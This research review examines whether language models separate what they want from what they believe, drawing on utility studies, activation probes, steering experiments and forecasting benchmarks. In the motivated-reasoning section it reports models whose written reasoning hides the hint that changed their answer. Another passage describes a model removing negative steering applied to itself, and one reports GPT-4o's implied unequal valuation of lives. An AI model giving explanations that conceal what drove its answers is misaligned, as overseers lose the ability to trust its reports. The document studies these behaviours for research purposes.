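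The experimenters asked each model what Robin might say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations might explain each remark. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes that it isn't. When choosing Robin's words, most of the models had her say that it was not safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that." But when given that sentence to explain, they picked her situation as a likely source. The models made this kind of error more often when they reasoned before answering. Depending on the model family, they accepted as explanations between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which they had ruled out the same remark. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning mode were fully consistent.

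Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about Moore's paradox and apply it, instead of reasoning about Robin. The models' written reasoning supports this. In the Qwen family and Claude Haiku, for example, more than 89 per cent of it mentioned Moore by name. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The mismatch between speaking and listening is better evidence, but without human answers to the same 12 situations it is hard to say how consistent an ordinary listener would be.

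Even perfect scores on these tests would be weak evidence about a model's own attitudes. A model that handles "Mary believes that the bridge is open" well has an accurate record of one fact about the world, Mary's belief, but the question here is how the model itself treats the claim that the bridge is open. In people, too, knowing about attitudes is different from keeping them apart. A psychologist who lectures on wishful thinking may still believe she will finish her book by the summer because she wants to, and a small child can keep pretend tea apart from real tea without being able to explain what pretending is. Models can also do well on the tests by drawing on their training text, which contains a great deal of philosophy, including discussions of Moore's paradox.

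An experimenter would learn more by asking an earnest question whose answer depends on the bridge, such as how long to allow for the drive to Mary's house. If the model plans a route across the bridge solely because of what Mary believes, it has confused her belief with its own, even if it can say exactly what she believes and why she might be wrong. A model that asks whether anyone has checked the bridge has kept the two beliefs separate, regardless of what it can say about Moore.

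## Finding out what a model wants, apart from what it expects

Suppose an airline's chat assistant changes the subject whenever a customer mentions a rival airline. The underlying model may want to avoid discussing rivals, or it may expect its persona, the Assistant, to avoid discussing them and write what it expects. On one view, these descriptions are equivalent. A language model writes by predicting, so a strong enough expectation that the Assistant will change the subject makes the Assistant change it.

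Much simpler machines have the same ambiguity. A robot that shakes hands, for example, might store a pattern of how a handshake goes and have a dial that sets how far it revises the pattern when the other person's hand moves differently. With the dial turned up, the robot revises the pattern and its hand goes limp, so the pattern works like a belief. With the dial turned down, the pattern works like a desire, because the robot keeps it and forces the other hand to match.

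### Preferences as a kind of expectation

Active inference, a theory of how brains work, applies this idea to organisms in general. An organism reduces the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses, either by revising the prediction or by acting until the world fits it. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* turns preferences into expectations with a formula, which in simplified notation is

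P(s) = σ(r(s), β)

Here r(s) is how good outcome s is for the agent, and P(s) is how strongly she expects it. The softmax function σ raises e to the power β × r(s) for each outcome, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1. If a driver gives reaching her sister's house a value of 2 and staying at home a value of 0, and β is 1, she expects to reach the house with a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. She then acts to make that come true. The textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* credits organisms with an "implicit optimism bias", according to a review. The reviewer doubts that bacteria, which also seek out nutrients, could have beliefs about what is likely.

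Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that the theory leaves important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained. *Active inference and speech motor control* describes one of their arguments. Under the theory, a single prediction can be a belief or a desire, depending on how much weight the brain gives it relative to the senses, but it cannot be both at once. Yet a driver can be almost certain that the bridge is shut and badly want it to be open. People also monitor their own movements and correct them midway, which would be hard if acting on a prediction meant discounting the senses.

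Defenders reply that some predictions take priority. *Born to act* equates desire with prediction, and holds that an organism's predictions of the states it needs to be in take priority over all its others. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, also use these "first priors" to explain motivation. But if some predictions resist evidence and drive action while others change with the evidence, the theory still distinguishes desire from belief under another name. The mathematics also suggests this distinction. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) observes that researchers write both preferences and predictions with the letter P, although the two usually differ, and that the preferences usually stay constant while the agent runs.

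### Telling the two apart

An experimenter could test the airline's assistant in this way by showing the model many real transcripts in which the same assistant talks freely about the rival. If the avoidance came from an expectation about the Assistant, it should weaken. If it came from a desire, the model might now predict that the Assistant will discuss the rival but still avoid the subject in its own replies. The experimenter could also forbid the model to change the topic and see whether it finds another way to avoid the subject, such as ending the chat.

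With these tests, an experimenter can distinguish a habit of speech from a character's desire, but she can't tell from behaviour alone whether the desire belongs to anything beyond the character. This is because a model that expects the Assistant to be a character who wants to avoid the rival will also predict that the character persists and finds ways round obstacles.

Andreas defines belief and desire in a way that a researcher could apply to the inside of a machine. A belief is a part of the agent's state that carries a lot of information about the agent's past observations. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about the agent's actions. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-no question whose answers are equally likely.

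Suppose a delivery robot has two internal variables. One copies a notice of whether the bridge is open, and the other holds the day's errand, either delivering across the river or staying in the depot. All four combinations are equally likely. If the errand is across the river, the robot takes the river road when the bridge is open and the hill road when it is shut.

| Variable | Information about the notice | Information about what the robot does |
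|---|---|---|
| Copy of the notice | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Errand | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Anyone who sees what the robot does can always work out its errand, but can work out what the notice said only on the half of days when the robot goes out. The errand and the notice both carry information about the robot's action, so the errand is distinguished as a desire by carrying no information about what the notice said.

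This definition causes some problems. A robot with the same errand every day would score 0 bits for it in both columns, because a variable that never changes carries no information. The experimenter therefore has to vary what the robot wants. A fixed belief such as 2 + 2 = 4, which already failed Smith's test, would count as a desire. A language model also often gets its wants from the same text as its evidence. If a prompt begins "You adore cheese", the resulting state carries a lot of information about what the model has read. For language models, a better definition would require a desire to be independent of evidence about whether the wanted thing is so, but would allow instructions to set it.

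With that change, the definition can be applied to the airline's assistant. If the state that causes the avoidance does not change when the model learns how the Assistant really behaves, and still affects what the model writes, it is a desire, even if one prefers to call it a very firm expectation.

### Measuring preferences by choices

Economists infer preferences from choices, and the same method works on models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. Because answers vary, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

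P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If a parrot has μ = 1.0, a goldfish has μ = 0.2, and both variances are 0.32, the distance is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

Such numbers are meaningful only if the model's choices are consistent. A model that prefers a parrot to a goldfish, a goldfish to a hamster and a hamster to a parrot has no consistent ranking of the three. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of triples in the largest models. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

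Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of its utilities for wins by individual candidates. This suggests a way to separate wanting from expecting that the study did not try. News that one candidate has pulled ahead should change how much the model values a Democratic win, but not how much it values a win by that candidate.

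Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

It is unclear how much of this is wanting. If researchers present the options in both orders, a model that always answers "A" comes out as indifferent. But in a forced choice, a model with no preference must still give an answer, and the format matters in other ways. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, cite a warning by Khan and others that how one asks substantially shapes what one measures. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the choice of protocol affects the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose.

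A model that only predicted which outcome a typical assistant would call better could also rank outcomes consistently, so consistency doesn't show whether a ranking reflects what the model wants or what it expects. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, and they suspect this is due to overlap in training text. The similarity would increase whether the models were learning a shared picture of what assistants prefer or acquiring the same wants.

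### From stated preferences to actions

A preference that never affects what a model does probably isn't a desire. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, therefore distinguish the principles a model states when asked general questions from the pattern of its decisions in specific situations. In people, the two often differ.

The evidence for models is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. But Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, describe experiments by Tagliabue and Dung in which models' stated topic preferences often predicted their choices in a virtual environment, even when those choices had a drawback. Berg and Kaiser also report that Ren and colleagues compared models' accounts of their feelings with several kinds of choice,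 including decisions to end a conversation, and found closer agreement in more capable models. Mikaelson and colleagues, however, found that models' preferences about matters specific to AI were often incoherent.

These studies measured different things, so they need not conflict. A model may have steady preferences about which tasks to do but only improvise its answers about its own future. Preferences about tasks are also easier to test, because the model can be required to do the task it chooses. *AI Revealed Preferences* did this with twenty models from ten providers and found some preferences the models shared.

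### Preferences inside the model

Gilg and colleagues searched the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B for what drives such choices. They had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, estimated each task's utility from the choices, and trained a probe to predict that utility from the activations at the end of the task's description. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and estimated utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

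The probe's direction also affected choices in Gemma. When the experimenters added it to the text of one task and subtracted it from the other, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1 per cent at one extreme of steering to about 99 per cent at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering produced no comparable change in Qwen, so the evidence there is only that the activations predict choices.

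The score also changes when the persona changes but the task stays the same. In one test, the experimenters changed only the sentence about one interest in a ten-sentence biography in the prompt, for example from fascination with talks on AI to boredom with them. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the interest had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks. A probe that registered only the task's topic would not have shown this change.

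It is still unclear whether the probe measures a want or an expectation, because a biography that gives a character an interest also gives the model reason to expect that the character will choose accordingly. One could test this by asking the Assistant to predict the choices of a colleague with opposite tastes. If the probe's score followed the colleague's tastes, the direction would represent what someone is likely to pick, regardless of who that person is.

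Berg and Kaiser ran a control of this kind in a different experiment. They built a direction from passages describing good and bad states of mind, such as contentment and dread. A model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. In the most careful version, the model wrote everything without steering. They then fed the text back through the model, steering it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

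The words were identical in every condition, so only the stored activations differed. In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. The effect was nearly absent in the one base model tested, and mostly emerged during a stage of post-training when developers train the model to favour some responses over others.

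But the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and when the model had to predict the choice of someone who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model represents the good or bad state as a property of the zone, not as a record of how the model felt there. That is closer to a belief that the zone is pleasant than to a desire of the model's own, although the model does act on it.

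Their last experiment comes closer to testing for a desire. They gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to control its own steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model did not tend to add positive steering, but it regularly removed negative steering, more often when the steering was stronger and more often than it removed random steering of equal size. Negative steering may harm the model's writing more than random steering does, and the model may have removed it for that reason. Still, the pattern is hard to explain as agreement with a description, since nobody had described the steering as bad.

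Gilg and colleagues cite a study by Sofroniew and others at Anthropic that found 171 directions for particular emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect what the model writes.

A direction that researchers call "value" can represent a belief rather than a want. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They compared activations just before and just after the assistant satisfied the rule. The resulting direction in Qwen3-8B tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. Steering the model up this direction on mathematics problems made it less likely to stop and correct itself. This estimate of success is a belief because it should match the facts.

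The two kinds of value are connected, though. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". After training, that word scored highest on the success direction 36 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent. When told to use their favourite word in naming parts of a program, some of these models also explained their code less, as they did when steered towards confidence. Training a preference had apparently made the model more confident about an unrelated task. However, raising the score of a word in the user's list did not make the model pick it more often, so the direction does not measure how attractive the word is.

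### Is the direction for "good" the direction for "true"?

If a model kept what it wants separate from what it believes, we would expect its preference direction to differ from its truth direction. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that the two largely coincide. They asked models whether they supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which the activations varied most. They found a second direction the same way, using simple factual statements, such as that one letter comes before another in the alphabet. In Qwen2.5-14B, the positions of the letter statements along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995.

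That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because two directions can sort statements identically even when they are at right angles. Suppose every correct statement has the activations (1, 1) and every incorrect one (−1, −1). The two coordinate axes are at right angles, but the statements' values along them have a correlation of 1. It is better to compare the directions themselves. Across the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two directions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a correlation close to 0, so these two do overlap, though far from completely.

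The overlap may also reflect agreement more than belief. Lu and colleagues read the activations at the last token before the answer, where the model is about to output "right" or "wrong". In Qwen2.5-3B, the letter-order direction tracked the model's verdict more closely than the truth. It separated the statements the model would label right from the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but its AUROC for separating true statements from false ones was only 0.719. The verdicts took different forms (A or B in one task, M or N in another), so the direction is not just a signal for the word "yes". Lu and colleagues themselves use the term "assent".

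The direction affects reasoning, whatever it represents. When models were steered towards a wrong answer, their output often included made-up premises to support it. One model's output justified putting "ice" before "house" in the dictionary on the grounds that "i" comes before "h".

Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe, trained only on choices between tasks, scored true statements higher than false ones, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. But in one version of the test, the prompt asked the model to say the statement, and an assistant that prefers honest tasks should rate a request to say something true more highly. When the prompt gave Gemma the persona of a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84, as expected if the probe tracked what the current persona likes to say. A separate program that only encodes the text distinguished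 true statements from false ones about as well, and an instruction to lie reversed its scores too. The result is weak evidence that the model confuses what it prefers with what is true.

No study seems to have compared a direction found from a model's choices between outcomes with a truth direction found from plain statements, when the model is not about to give a verdict. Such an experiment would need statements in which truth and the model's preference vary independently. The experimenter would first check by forced choice that the model has the preferences she assumes.

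| | The model would prefer it to be so | The model would prefer it not to be so |
|---|---|---|
| True | Smallpox no longer spreads among people | Malaria still kills children |
| False | Doctors can cure every cancer | Smallpox killed thousands of people last year |

She would train the truth probe on dull facts and the preference probe on hypothetical outcomes, then apply both to all four kinds of statement. If the attitudes are separate, the truth score should depend on whether a statement is true, and the preference score on whether what it describes is wanted. If, across many pairs, falsehoods like "Doctors can cure every cancer" had much higher truth scores than falsehoods like the smallpox one, preference would be affecting the truth score.

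She could then steer along the preference direction and see whether the truth scores move. She would have to measure them at a later layer than the one she steers, because at the same layer any shift would only reflect the angle between the two directions. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya did something similar in *Value Entanglement* with two other kinds of "good", moral and grammatical. In some models, a sentence's moral value had too much influence on how the model represented its grammaticality, and removing the morality direction corrected this.

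### Whether models have desires

The case that some AI systems already have desires is strongest for language agents, programs that combine a model with files for its memories, goals and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe agents living in a simulated town called Smallville. One began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans.

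This agent seems to meet the standard condition for desire, a disposition to act towards what it wants. It also qualifies if having a desire means being interpretable as having one, because its many conversations have little in common apart from the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss one theory on which it might not qualify, that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If machines can't be conscious, they can't have desires of that kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it, yet still wants to do what is right.

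In Smallville, a belief is a sentence in the agent's memory, and a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that". The model reads both as text, so the program labels the attitudes for it. The agent may have a desire in the sense these theories require, even if the model inside it sometimes treats a party the agent wants as already arranged.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that a model on its own is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of its outputs, though they find its behaviour in games suggestive. Their doubt is reasonable, since one sentence in a biography can change a model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences shared by all the personas, which might be expected if a single agent lay behind them, and found no clear sign of one.

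The instability of preferences across personas is a weaker objection to attributing desires to a persona. If the Assistant reliably chooses some tasks over others because of a state that researchers can find and alter, that state pushes it towards action. It is much less clear whether the state persists when the Assistant is prevented from getting what it chose, because most of these experiments end as soon as the model has chosen. A researcher could test this by cancelling the chosen task, offering the other one, and seeing whether the model tries to get back to its first choice.

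## Whether wants distort judgments of fact

A project manager may expect her project to finish on time partly because she wants it to. Wishful reasoning, in people or in models, means judging an outcome more or less likely when only its value has changed. Overconfidence alone doesn't count. A model that gives every funding bid an 80 per cent chance of success is wrong about funding bids, but if it gives the same figure whoever benefits, wants haven't distorted its estimate.

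The clearest test is to give a model the same evidence twice with the stakes reversed. For example, an assistant reads a file on a theatre's grant bid and estimates the bid's chances. In one version the assistant works for the theatre, and in the other for a museum that gets the money if the bid fails. The file is identical in both, so if the estimate is higher when the assistant works for the theatre, the difference probably comes from the stakes.

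That inference fails if the stakes carry information. A model might assume, for instance, that a theatre with its own forecaster also writes good bids. To prevent this, the experimenter can tell the model about both employers and say that a coin toss decided which one it works for. She should also check by forced choice that the model prefers the outcome its employer wants. She should ask for a forecast and not a plan, because a cautious treasurer may plan as if the bid will fail without believing that it will. And she should ask about both success and failure, in case the model overstates the chance of whatever event a question mentions. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

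| | "How likely is the bid to succeed?" | "How likely is the bid to fail?" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant works for the theatre | 65 | 45 |
| Assistant works for the museum | 55 | 55 |

Each row adds up to 110, which suggests that the model adds about 5 points to whatever the question mentions. Combining the two answers removes this habit:

corrected chance of success = (P(success) + 100 − P(failure)) / 2

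The corrected chance is 60 per cent for the theatre's assistant and 50 per cent for the museum's, so the stakes shift it by 10 percentage points. The studies closest to this design each omit part of it, usually the reversal of the stakes.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models from eight companies about 60 situations with no stated odds. In one, a neighbourhood clothing shop is deciding whether to sell online. A few regular customers have asked about it, and the owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop. One question asks how likely online sales are to become profitable, and a separate one asks how likely they are not to. The instructions told the models to ignore whether an outcome would be good or bad.

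The benchmark's score, called Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. Each model's score was similar across languages.

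As a control, the researchers added 15 questions that state the odds, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25 per cent of its applicants. Every model gave the stated figure, so Skew was zero. They conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to work out a probability. That is probably right, but a model is unlikely to make any kind of error when it only has to copy a number from the prompt, so we can't tell from the control what kind of error the models make elsewhere.

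### What the score detects

The formula for Skew can be rearranged as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. In the theatre example, Skew is +10 in both rows, even though the stakes moved the model's estimate by 10 points. An optimist who answers 70 for success and 30 for failure scores 0, because the answers add up to 100.

Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a hypothetical model that gives a start-up a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure. The two chances add up to 15 points less than 100, so the model scores −15, which counts as pessimism. In a real case from their appendix, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 per cent chance of passing an exam and a 20 per cent chance of not passing. They describe these answers, which score −8, as pessimistic. A model that gave the student a 20 per cent chance of passing and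 a 72 per cent chance of not passing would also score −8.

Skew therefore detects incoherence, meaning that a model's two answers add up to more or less than 100. The separate averages for success and failure are more relevant to optimism. The paper gives them for six models, from a smaller run. The last column applies the correction from the theatre example:

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Corrected chance of success |
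|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

After the correction, the six models are within about 5 points of one another. Sonnet, supposedly a pessimist, is level with Haiku and slightly above Gemini Pro, both supposedly optimists. Four of the six models rated failure, on average, as more likely than success. The situations have no known odds, so nobody can say whether 47 per cent is too high or too low.

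In their defence, Cho and Koshiyama say that Skew measures a model's consistency with itself, not its distance from the truth or from human judgment, and that its size is meaningful only in comparisons between models. They also use the separate averages, defining a classic optimist as a model that puts success above 50 and failure below it, and a pessimist as the reverse. By this definition, none of the six models is an optimist, and Haiku and Gemini Pro are pessimists, although the main results list both as optimistic. They also say that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers and is not optimistic in a particular direction. The defence is fair, but it doesn't support the headline claim that fourteen of the sixteen models are optimistic.

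In a smaller check that is more relevant to wishful reasoning, Cho and Koshiyama changed who the situation was about, from a stranger to "you" or a close friend asking for advice. This made a difference of less than 2 points in the two models they tested. They take this as evidence that the models were not trying to please the user. It is also slight evidence against wishful reasoning, since people usually want good outcomes more for themselves and their friends than for strangers. The evidence is only slight because the change in wording may not make a model want any particular outcome.

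Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with the assistants made from them. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9. In the one Gemma pair, it went from −17.5 to +36.0. In the one Mistral pair, it fell by 2.8 points, but only 11 per cent of the base model's answers were usable. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the model families differ because the companies used different training rewards.

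Post-training clearly had an effect, but these scores don't show that it affected optimism. A Skew of +36 means that the Gemma assistant's probabilities for success and failure added up to 136 per cent rather than 100, an average of 68 per cent, so the model overstates the chance of whichever outcome a question mentions.

The result of asking a model to correct itself is just as hard to interpret. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to compensate. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (figures rounded). They say this removes only about a third of its Skew of +10, but Skew adds two estimates, so if the warning lowered both by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2. The model would then be more coherent but no less optimistic.

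### Answers that drift towards the ideal

When people think of a typical amount of something, such as hours of television watched in a day, the figure is often closer to what they consider ideal than the average is. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, found a similar drift in language models. They asked a model for the average A of some quantity, for its ideal I, and for a single sample S, and measured the drift as

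α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 if the average (A) is above the ideal (I) and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample moves from the average towards the ideal. Dividing α by the distance between A and I gives the fraction of the way it moves. For example, people in an earlier study put the average at 3.38 hours of television a day and the ideal at 1.63, a distance of 1.75. Their mean sample was 2.87, so α is 0.51, which is about 29 per cent of the way to the ideal.

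With familiar quantities, it is hard to know what figures a model has learned. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a list of how many hours a hundred people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Beside each number was a grade from A+ to D−. They then asked the model to pick a sample number of glubbing hours, and also asked it for the average. These are the means over a hundred runs:

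| Hours with the best grades | Average the model reported | Sample it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Close to 45 | 45.01 | 44.95 |

The samples shifted towards the numbers with better grades, though much further downwards than upwards. When the experimenters gave the best grade to other numbers, the samples shifted towards those instead. There was no significant shift when the grades were random or when there were no grades.

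This is close to the theatre experiment, because the hours stay the same and only their value changes. By that standard, the reported average is the most important result, though Sivaprasad and colleagues treat it as a check. This average, the model's estimate of a fact about glubbing, stayed within 0.1 of 45 whichever hours had the best grades. GPT-4 estimated the average correctly but still picked a different number. However, the hundred listed numbers may have left little room for wishful reasoning. A harder test would list only five people's hours and ask how many hours the next person is likely to spend glubbing.

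Picking a sample may not be a judgment of fact. Someone asked for a sample from a list of graded essays might sensibly choose a good one. The drift toward the ideal is more worrying when somebody uses the sample as a forecast. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) describes GPT-4 acting as a doctor and assigning recovery times to patients. Its samples tended to be shorter than its own average, in the direction of its ideal.

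Models may also just be bad at sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can state a distribution correctly but fail to draw from it, apparently because of post-training. The glubbing controls don't rule this out. Sivaprasad and colleagues used a statistical test that compares the ranks of the values, so a model that answered 45 every time would pass as matching the list. A model that samples badly might settle on one prominent number, and the grades might change which number is prominent. That would explain the drift without any distorted belief about glubbing.

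The evidence on familiar quantities is weaker. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, a table of results generated without randomness shows that the model put average daily consumption at 2,500 calories and the ideal at 2,000, but gave a sample of 4. For many other quantities, from weekly hours of exercise to the percentage of pupils who cheat in an exam, the sample was 3. The model was apparently not sampling the quantities it was asked about. Yet the sample of 4 calories counts as a drift towards the ideal, because both the sample and the ideal are below the average.

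The published version covers 500 quantities and 15 models, and Sivaprasad and colleagues again find that samples tend to fall on the ideal side of the average. But the test still records only which side of the average each sample falls on, so even an absurdly low number counts as a success whenever the ideal is below the average. The glubbing experiment doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence.

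### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

A request for a sample doesn't specify whether the model should give a typical case or a good one. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking separate questions. Six models read short cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Each model was asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people do report it, or whether it would report the crime itself.

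On average, the models said that reporting the culprit is right, and that they would do it, more than 90 per cent of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit is close to the witness. For example, o3-mini judged it right to report a best friend who is burgling a house, but predicted that people would not, out of loyalty.

The models' view of what people do was therefore far from their view of what people ought to do. The two would probably be closer if wants strongly distorted judgments of fact. The estimate of one half could still be too high, since the study has no data on how real witnesses behave in these cases. The researchers compared the models' predictions with four annotators' answers on 80 cases, but the annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it. The models' answers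 about themselves closely matched their view of what is right, but those answers are decisions, and a decision can differ from what most people do without any mistake about the facts.

Post-training may still pull predictions about people toward approved behaviour. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. They correlated the probabilities that each model gave to the possible moves, such as "accept" and "reject", with what people did. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

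The post-trained models did better on single-round games, on choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model to predict what people endorse instead of what they do. This works for simple choices but fails once players begin to bluff and retaliate.

If they are right, this is the best evidence that something like an ideal affects a model's judgments of fact. But a correlation falls whenever predictions get worse, whether they make people seem too kind or too spiteful. "Normative" here can also mean either what people approve of or what game theory recommends. In the single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both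 players betray each other at that equilibrium, so a prediction closer to it is not a kinder view of people. The predictions may have moved towards textbook answers, which a model can learn without wanting anything.

### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning biased towards a conclusion the person already wants. In one study, people read a summary of an energy law, and those who had been told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position.

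Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated this study and three similar ones with ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They measured how well each model's average answers matched people's across the different versions of a study, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. No model matched people closely. GPT-4o mini had the best score, 0.53 on the energy law, but it scored −0.26 on a study about oil drilling and immigration. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of some comparisons.

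However, the models had no assigned persona, and so no party. Asking such a model to justify its party affiliation gives it no obvious reason to prefer one conclusion, so the lack of a human-like effect is unsurprising. The studies also mainly measured support for policies, and people can change their support for a policy without changing their view of any fact. Pate and colleagues mention earlier work in which models given a political affiliation did show biases resembling motivated reasoning, but those biases could come from playing the role.

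Computer scientists also use "motivated reasoning" for something that need not involve a want. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. They call the reasoning motivated if the model switches to the hinted option. They were most interested in cases where the written reasoning never mentions the hint and presents the answer as if the model had worked it out.

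They then trained probes on the models' activations. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted whether it would switch to the hinted option about as well as another model, GPT-5 nano, did after reading all of the reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. In two of the three models, a probe could also identify the option the hint favoured with more than 86 per cent accuracy, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

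The written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to why these models answered as they did, but this doesn't show that they wanted the hinted answer to be true. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a model that is unsure of the answer should give it some weight. The models did roughly that, following hints most on questions of common sense and least on algebra, where they could calculate the answer themselves. The early probe may have been detecting how unsure the model was, since an unsure model is more likely to take a hint. The fault in these cases is that the explanation leaves out the hint, which affected the answer.

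The method would work well for studying wishful reasoning if stakes replaced the hints. The experimenter would ask the model the theatre question with each employer, label the cases where the forecast changed, and train a probe to predict those cases from the activations before the reasoning. If the probe could predict a shift that the written reasoning explained entirely by the strength of the bid, the reasoning would be a rationalisation of an estimate influenced by the stakes.

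### Other reasons for a hopeful answer

Assistants often sound hopeful, and one plausible reason is that they learn this tone in post-training. Raters may prefer encouraging answers, which could teach a model to give higher estimates of success as well as to add kind words. In the theatre experiment, such a tone would raise the estimate of success by a similar amount for both employers, so comparing the two would cancel out its effect. The base model should also lack the tone. Comparing the separate averages for success and failure across the eleven pairs in OptimismBench could help to test this explanation.

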